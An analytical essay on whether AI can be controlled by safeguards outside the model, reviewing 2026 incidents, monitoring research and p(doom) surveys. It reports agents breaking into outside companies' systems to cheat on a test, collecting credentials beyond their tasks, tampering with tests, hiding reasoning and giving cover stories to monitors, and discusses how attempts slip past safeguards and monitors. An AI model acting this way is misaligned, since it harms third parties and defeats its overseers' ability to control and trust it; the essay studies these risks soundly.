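Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without solving alignment, because most of a machine's safety comes from the system around it. Flying is safe partly because engines are good, but also because pilots train in simulators, mechanics follow checklists and investigators publish what they learn from crashes. On this view, engineers can treat an AI model that sometimes does the wrong thing as another unreliable component, and they have long built reliable systems from such components. People who fear extinction reply that AI, unlike earlier components, could work out how to get around the rest of the system.

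### Safety outside the model

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that discussions of control focus too heavily on two extremes, in which developers either align a model and leave safety decisions to it or have a person approve everything it does. Constant approval is so slow that the person starts approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor takes the business. Most of the useful methods lie between these extremes, and many are decades old.

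Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills. Under the rule of *least privilege*, which comes from computer security, the agent can pay approved suppliers but can't add new ones. A *circuit breaker* stops all payments if the day's total exceeds a set amount. A *fail-safe* keeps the money where it is if the software malfunctions. The company holds each payment for a day so that somebody can cancel it. The agent sends unusual bills to a person, and auditors check a sample every month. These safeguards limit how much money the company can lose, even if the agent is dishonest or incompetent.

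Narayanan and Kapoor also want the main defenses against misuse to be outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email to an employee often lacks the information to distinguish a recruiter from a thief, since both might send the same words. The employer's mail filters and login procedures are better placed to stop the thief. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they extend this reasoning to society as a whole and recommend resilience.

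"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that the companies that build and use AI will do most of the work of keeping it under control, because accidents cost them money, and it calls for regulators to fill the gaps. Its example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo, lost its license and fell behind. But the paper acknowledges that social media went differently. People can usually tell when a car has caused a crash, whereas researchers still argue about how recommendation algorithms have affected people.

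AI agents may turn out to be more like social media in this respect. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI itself identified its models as the source. If it had not, neither customers nor regulators would have known whom to blame.

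### Models as insiders

In October, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave a current version of the engineering argument in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He proposes that companies treat advanced models as they treat employees with access to important systems. A bank doesn't let its tellers audit their own tills, even though it doesn't assume they are thieves. Nadella likewise says that models can be a risk without being malicious, since anyone capable with access can make mistakes or come under someone else's control.

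His main rule is that the controls must be outside the model, where the model can't change them. Every significant action should leave a record that nobody can tamper with, and no model should evaluate its own work. An authorized person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. He thinks models should test one another, but warns that a company can end up with one opaque model monitoring another inside opaque software, which he calls "nested black boxes".

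Nadella sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", which is reasonable for a company that has to decide this year what an AI agent may access. But controls on insiders have a mixed record even with people. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who helped run computer systems for the US National Security Agency, copied a vast number of secret files, and his job gave him much of the access he needed. The hardest insiders to control are those who maintain the controls, and AI is moving into that position at companies where it writes most of the code. The threat of prison also deters employees but not AI, and an AI could make many copies of itself. A company that followed Nadella's advice would have to keep people in charge of building and checking its safeguards, which will look increasingly expensive as AI gets better at the work.

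### When the system can respond to its overseers

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be much easier to control if it does not become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a researcher at one of the leading companies says that if models become "actually smarter than us", then "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many of today's safety methods will stop working.

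Much of safety engineering deals with failures that happen by chance. If three independent safeguards each miss one failure in ten, all three together miss only one in a thousand. This calculation breaks down against a system that looks for gaps, because it will tend to find whatever weakness the safeguards share. It can also keep trying. If each attempt has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

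1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts will almost certainly stop any one agent. But if 1,200 agents each try once, there is a 70% chance that at least one gets through, and the chance would be higher if the agents shared what they learned.

The same arithmetic can help the defenders. If a monitor detects only one attempt in a hundred and its misses are independent, it is very unlikely to miss a thousand attempts in a row. An agent that needs many attempts is therefore likely to be detected before it succeeds. The danger comes from an agent that needs few attempts, or from people who don't act on the monitor's alerts.

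The other part of the objection is that training may reward models for appearing to do a task well rather than for doing it well. Developers can reward only what they can measure. A model that has to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or tamper with the tests, and a grader who sees only the test results will reward both equally. Training then strengthens whichever approach the model used. The problem gets worse as tasks become harder for people to check.

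Ordinary engineering has dealt with products that behave differently when tested. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution mainly during them. The official tests were reliable only for cars that behaved the same everywhere, so they missed the cheating. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the open road. Road testing was an ordinary remedy, and discovering the cheating late was tolerable because each car did limited harm. But testing a dangerous enough AI system in real conditions could itself cause an accident.

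### The escapes of 2026

In the summer and fall of 2026, four leading AI companies disclosed that their models had entered outside computer systems without permission. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the main cases.

| Disclosed | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability |
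| July 30 | Anthropic | Models broke into three organizations during security exercises |
| August 5 | Meta | A model reached the internet during a test and hacked a company |
| September 18 | Google | Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test |
| September 24 | OpenAI | An agent had entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June |

Australia's prime minister made the last of these public and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes another case in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and posed as its administrator. He objects to the word "rogue" because it anthropomorphizes the agents, which he says makes good headlines but hides the important issues.

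These cases are weaker evidence of an industry-wide pattern than they seem, because the same outside firm, Irregular, was running the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that had let its model onto the internet. This supports critics who attribute such incidents to security lapses rather than disobedient machines. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. However, most of those runs may have given the model no way out, in which case the rate is a poor guide to how often a model would use an opening if it had one.

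About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over six days, and some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to cheat on a very difficult test by looking for answers on other people's computers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

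OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains good evidence for the engineering view. The company admits that it ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later tested models with its usual customer setup, their tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also has software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not been running it on these tests. It calculates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

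Both figures somewhat overstate how well the safeguards work. OpenAI studied the incident before deciding what its monitors would have caught, and the next failure may look different. The customer setup also includes written instructions to the model, so part of the hundredfold improvement probably came from the model following them. These instructions aren't a safeguard outside the model in Nadella's sense, and they would be much less effective with a model disposed to ignore them.

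The same account also contains much evidence for people who distrust the training method. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, and training then reinforced it, as one would expect if the argument about looking good is right. The company's human safeguards also worked badly. A team noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, put great weight on these missed chances. Better monitoring software would not have helped if the warning had again failed to reach someone who could act on it.

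Jackson and Ford are also troubled by the limits of the outside investigation, which METR carried out with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents were mainly trying to pass the test and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of that.

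### Kaplan's reading

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, thinks the attack on Hugging Face counts against the fear of runaway machines. He wrote *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* for Persuasion the day after OpenAI disclosed the attack. He points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards against this sort of behavior and told its model to attack software. Once the model was out, it finished its assigned task and reported the results rather than pursuing an agenda of its own. Kaplan concludes that if somebody gave an AI the task and the means to destroy humanity, people would be at fault, because "there is no 'them'".

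The August findings confirm part of this. The agents broke into other companies' computers to do well on a test, and nobody has found a secret plan behind it. But the findings fit less well with the picture of a tool that finishes its job and stops. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but carried on for days because they mistakenly thought it wouldn't be enough. Some drifted from their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, a small instance of instrumental convergence. Others recognized that the attack was wrong and declined to join, which is some evidence that their training in good conduct had an effect.

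Kaplan would call all of this a bug, since the software failed to do what its owners intended. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the bug is. Anyone trying to control agents needs to know whether they will stay within their permissions, and these agents did not, whether or not they wanted anything. Kaplan favors regulation. In October he told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the idea of AI rising up to wipe out humanity was "complete and absolute nonsense". But he also distinguished agents from chatbots, which he compared to a dog that can bark but can't bite.

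Other skeptics stress how little damage the attack did. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls the fallout "exceptionally limited" and lists safeguards that would stop something worse, such as banks' offline backups and the fact that launching a nuclear weapon almost always takes several people. These are good examples because they don't depend on understanding the AI, but they protect only a few things that people have long recognized as critical. Most companies' computers have no comparable safeguards. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, attacks Patel's description of the agents as a series of secret civilizations. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also finds the language misleading but agrees that companies must massively improve the isolation of their tests.

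Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and denies that the agents were cheating or hacking. He thinks OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly and they followed a logical path to an outside server. Poor restrictions explain how the agents got out, but not why so many used the opening to break into another company when a few left it alone.

### Does good behavior carry over?

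Developers would need to rely less on outside safeguards if they could train a model to behave well in situations it had never met. *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 Anthropic paper by Kutasov and colleagues, reports some encouraging evidence from experiments on older Claude models. The researchers trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, then tested how the model itself behaved in fictional dilemmas. Its misconduct on that test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. It also helped to train on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

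Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on cases like those in the test. The model's test score improved, but its behavior in separate audits did not. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the model had become safer. The result supports the worry that training can make a model look safe without making it safer, but it also shows that some kinds of training avoid this problem better than others.

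By December Anthropic sounded less hopeful. Jack Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside models, wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the May experiments, since a method can work on one test of older models while most methods disappoint. Lindsey's statement deserves some weight because Anthropic would benefit from saying the opposite, though it isn't a measurement.

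This news does little to undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because they never relied much on alignment. If anything, it strengthens their case for controls outside the model. But those controls have to work without much help from the model's own restraint, and one of the most important, monitoring the model's reasoning, is getting weaker. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told recent models to escape from weak simulated test environments, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The models were following instructions, so this measures what they can do, not what they are inclined to do. The findings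 still make OpenAI's plan to read its models' reasoning look less secure than it did in August.

### Doubts about the strongest models

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Those models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. According to the sources, the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

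These claims come from anonymous sources, and nobody outside the companies can examine the models. "Many employees" could also mean a small share of the staff at two large companies. But neither company denied that there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

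Some of the staff want to keep the strongest models for internal use only. The best objection came from an Anthropic spokesperson, who told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The main model behind the attack on Hugging Face was one OpenAI kept for internal use. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but the model still runs inside a company whose computers hold the means to copy and improve it.

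OpenAI's conduct in September is a better example of ordinary safeguards working. It paused the training of its most advanced models, and two days later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns, according to Ortutay. Managers at an airline or a power station should respond to employees' safety concerns in the same way. Some OpenAI employees doubt that this will last, and told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

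### What would favor each side

If the engineering view is right, failures should become rarer and milder as models improve, at least where companies apply their full safeguards. On the opposing view, better models will find more gaps and hide their failures better. So far the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's safeguards apparently reduce bad behavior greatly, but cheating grew during training, and monitoring has become harder.

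Tracking this requires both the failure rate and the number of incidents. If the rate falls to a tenth of its earlier level while companies run a hundred times as many agents, there will be ten times as many incidents, even though each agent has become safer. The lower rate is an improvement for routine accidents, but the total matters more for irreversible failures, because even one would do permanent harm.

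A falling count could also mean that models have learned to conceal their failures. Companies can check for this by having a model misbehave on purpose and seeing how often their monitors notice. The engineering view gains support if monitors keep catching nearly all of these planted failures as models become more capable. It loses support if monitors catch fewer each year, or if models behave well in tests but worse when they see no sign of being tested. An agent that kept its access after finishing its task, or resisted being shut down, would be much stronger evidence of a takeover risk than one that cheated to get a better score.

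At present, nobody outside the companies can make most of these comparisons. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. It wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent investigators look for the root causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The proposal is close to what aviation does after a crash, and both camps have reason to support it.

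Even a good record would leave room for disagreement, because safeguards that work on this year's models may fail against a later model that understands those safeguards better than its overseers do. The overseers will have better AI by then, but they would have to be able to trust it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's approach may eventually need some of the alignment research it was supposed to make unnecessary.

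## How much can disputed probabilities support?

Nobody can test safeguards on a system that doesn't exist yet, so people who want to judge the danger of superintelligence often rely on estimates of the probability of catastrophe, sometimes called *p(doom)*. The highest and lowest estimates from researchers and forecasters differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even among people who have studied the question for weeks.

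### What researchers and forecasters have estimated

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers.

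Other respondents got different versions of the question. The median was again 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years, but 10% when it gave people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause. This is odd, because an outcome with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same outcome from any cause. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a smaller survey in 2022 had found the same difference. Mentioning loss of control seems to have raised people's estimates.

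*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

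The institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked the panel in May and June 2026 for the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Experts answered for two scenarios. In one, AI progress by 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The table gives the median answers.

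| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If these were the only two possibilities and equally likely, someone who agreed with the median expert would put the chance of more than 800 million deaths by 2100 at 6%. The chance of extinction would have to be lower.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, got more alarming answers about smaller disasters. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. They estimated that if governments and companies added no new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100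 billion in damage. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

The two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Together these imply a roughly 15% chance of such an event by 2031. Saeri's panel gave higher figures for at least two of its 24 individual risks, dangerous capabilities and the race to build AI (16.6%), even though its threshold for deaths was much higher. Its definition of catastrophe also included harms that are hard to count, such as the collapse of democracy, which may explain part of the difference.

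People also leave out details when they repeat numbers. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that was the median among the AI experts. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth as high.

### Dates for superhuman AI

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people differ widely too. In its November 2026 timelines update, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down considerably. The update put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Later that month, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's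 median date for the full automation of work was 2040.

LEAP's experts expected a longer wait. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The experts were predicting when most of the panel would agree that it had arrived, so their answers are partly predictions of other people's opinions. The institute had already revised its report on *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error involving this kind of question.

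The experts also answered before AI's mathematical results in fall 2026, which might have changed their minds. In 2025, a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), but AI solved one in September 2026.

None of these dates is a probability of extinction. Whether someone expects superintelligence next year or in 2090, they could think it will be harmless or think it will kill everyone. An early date leaves less time to prepare, which is a reason to think the risk is higher, but how much higher depends on what people expect superintelligence to do.

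### Why the estimates differ

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a study of this disagreement, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. By the end, the median worried expert gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, down from 25%. The median skeptic gave 0.12%, up from 0.10%.

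Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Doubt about AI's abilities doesn't explain it either, because both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically important fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

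The two groups also started from different assumptions. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, as it usually has, while the worried experts thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried experts also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics considered a poor way to predict the future.

Part of the gap came from the study's definition, which counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. A takeover that left billions comfortable but powerless would not count. When participants considered a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the worried group's median estimate was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%.

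The participants looked for evidence that might narrow their disagreement by 2030. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. AI models have since broken out of tests and into other companies' computers, so it would be useful to repeat the study and see whether the skeptics' views have changed.

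Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises, then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. Where two arguments conflicted, the researchers looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. About 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present facts, and only 11% were about values.

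LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with defenses developing alongside it. A personal AI assistant, for example, could block another AI's attempts at manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares keeping a self-modifying system safe forever to writing the most complex program in history without a single bug, and thinks people would not get a second chance.

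Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and people don't always say what they think. But if Koçak and colleagues are right, evidence about how AI behaves should be able to change more minds than an appeal to values, though the 2023 study suggests it will do so slowly.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) found a similar split among 111 AI experts. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw future AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term, and the least worried experts knew the least about such safety concepts. Reading more about safety might make skeptics worry more, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. The most worried experts, however, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

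Some differences between estimates have more to do with who is asked, and how, than with theories of AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey that asked people attending an event on AI risk at Harvard nearly the same question AI Impacts had asked researchers. Before the event, the attendees' median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. People interested enough to attend were probably more worried than most. Wording can matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower after they saw the odds of other unlikely events.

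### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on any of these estimates. They say a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability should be able to explain where the number came from, and they think nobody can. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise.

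An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a *reference class*. Extinction from AI has no good reference class. We can infer little from past animal extinctions or industrial revolutions about whether people would lose control of a superintelligence.

A well-tested theory can sometimes take the place of past cases in estimating a risk. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, even though humans have never experienced one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as asteroids get larger. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to human extinction.

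A forecaster who has no past cases or theory to rely on can still appeal to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that a track record would hardly reveal a habit of overestimating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an answer below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other was better. A forecaster could therefore overestimate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

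Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles, giving a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. They acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for deciding who has to justify a policy, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high.

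The evidence since then partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025 the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scored forecasts on 38 short-term questions from its 2022 tournament. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so the results don't show whose estimates to trust. But the two had also written that anyone who used the estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', and the superforecasters did worse on AI. On average, they had given a 9.7% chance to the progress AI made on four tests, while the experts had given it 24.6%.

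Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that once somebody publishes an estimate, later forecasters may stay close to it. Language models seem to do this. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys. Someone who consults several chatbots could easily believe in a consensus that experts have never reached.

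In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give a number still assume one. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies suited to a range of possible estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what range they mean. A government that decides against a precaution is also judging that the danger is too small to justify it.

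Hickman adds that numbers make it easier to see when people change their minds. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying there would be no invasion, they had raised it to 70%. Russia invaded on February 24. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but it does little to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection, because there have been many wars and humanity has never gone extinct.

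Hickman is right that governments can't avoid making some judgment about the risk, but that doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader of their essay asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. It seems they should, because uncertainty about the estimates is no reason to plan only for the low ones.

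### From a probability to a decision

A rough estimate may still be enough to make a decision. As a doctoral researcher commented on Marcus's blog, p(doom) matters only in relation to particular decisions. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost society C, and a catastrophe would cost L. Without the restriction, the probability of a catastrophe is p. If the restriction removes a share r of that risk, it prevents an average loss of r × p × L. The restriction is worthwhile if this is more than it costs:

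r × p × L > C, which means p > C / (r × L)

Let C be 1 and L be 100, so that the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as the cost of the restriction. If the restriction removes a fifth of the risk, r is 0.2 and the threshold is 1 / (0.2 × 100), or 5%. A government that puts the risk at 10% should adopt the restriction, and one that puts it at 3% should not. The threshold changes a great deal with r:

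| Share of the risk removed (r) | Restriction pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 100% |

Someone who puts the risk at 15% but thinks the restriction would remove only a twentieth of it should oppose the restriction, while someone who puts the risk at 3% but thinks the restriction would halve it should support the restriction.

A restriction could also increase the risk, for instance by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Suppose it makes a catastrophe a tenth more likely, so that r is −0.1. Society then bears the cost of 1 plus an extra average loss of 10 × p. The total is 1.5 if p is 5%, and 6 if p is 50%. This restriction isn't justified at any value of p, and people who think a catastrophe is more likely have more reason to oppose it.

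The dispute over policy therefore depends on r as much as on p. Narayanan and Kapoor think r is below zero for restrictions on AI development, and if they are right, a higher estimate of p strengthens their case. But their objection to estimates of p also applies to estimates of r, because nobody has a reference class for how much a ban on superintelligence would raise or lower the chance of extinction.

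Saeri and colleagues provide some evidence about r for catastrophic harm, though not for extinction. Their experts thought that practical safeguards would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities over five years, but that it would still be above 10%. The chance was 21.5% to begin with, so the safeguards would remove at most about half of the risk. This estimate is an informed guess about a broad set of measures, so a government can't use it to judge how well any one restriction would work.

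People also have to agree on the assumptions behind p. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid. If forecasters expect people to deflect any asteroid that threatens the Earth, they will put the risk close to zero, but people will still need to deflect asteroids. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that AI would kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first, so a government can't use their low estimates as a reason not to make those rules.

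The value of L was also arbitrary. If a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as the restriction and r is 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.05%, which is below even the skeptics' 0.12%. One skeptic in the 2023 study said that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because either was "too damn high". Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes L so large that even a minute chance of extinction outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. But a very large L also makes C unimportant, so the decision depends almost entirely on r, and restriction is favored only if r is above zero.

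A single figure for C does not show who bears the burden. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restrictions on open models, which would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from those models. A government might reasonably want stronger evidence before placing a burden on a few people than before spreading it across everyone.

The formula also leaves out the possibility of waiting. Suppose C, L and r are 1, 100 and 0.2 again, and that p is equally likely to be 11% or 1%. The average is 6%, so restricting now has an average net benefit of 0.2. If research over the next year would show which figure is right, the government could wait and restrict only if the risk turned out to be 11%, which would raise the average net benefit to 0.6. But if the delay halved what the restriction could achieve, because companies had already built the systems it was meant to prevent, the average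 net benefit of waiting would be only 0.05, and it would be better to act at once.

Waiting for evidence also helps only if the evidence arrives and changes the decision. The participants in the 2023 study did not expect much agreement about p by 2030. Evidence about r might come sooner, because a government can try a small restriction and see whether companies obey it, move abroad or find a way around it.

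## What the two framings do to policy

Governments have been adopting, rejecting and rewriting AI rules since 2023, so some of each side's claims about the other's influence can be checked. Critics of extinction framing say it leads governments to license developers and restrict open models, concentrates power in a few companies, intensifies an arms race and erodes public trust if no disaster comes. Critics of incremental framing say it removes the reason to act early, delays rules until after harm occurs and gives people who want no rules an excuse.

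### Resilience or nonproliferation

*Nonproliferation* policies limit who may build or hold the most capable AI. They include licenses for developers, export controls on chips and bans on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. These policies make sense to someone who fears superintelligence, since a government can monitor a few companies more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reasoning in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but they reject nonproliferation because they don't expect a superintelligence and think the policy would worsen the dangers they do expect.

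They also doubt that it can work for long. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but these weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI needs nothing so hard to obtain. The methods are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To delay the spread of AI by more than a few months, a government would have to restrict open models, require approval for releases and perhaps limit where researchers may move. They ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop.

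Their more interesting objection is that concentration makes society fragile. If thousands of products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, as computer worms did in the 2000s when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. If someone steals the model or its alignment training fails, a country that relied on keeping AI in a few hands has little else to protect it. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access needed to find such problems early. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a developer who distrusts users may let the model decide what is safe and give it private information, such as a user's search history, so it can judge the user's intent. That gives the model more autonomy and access, which is how they think AI could become dangerous.

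*Resilience* is policy that prepares society to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who compared it with three other ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution try to prevent harm, which is difficult when nobody knows what the harm will be. Liability makes someone pay afterward, but it can be hard to prove who caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals for resilience into four groups.

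| Aim | Examples | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labor markets | Still helps |
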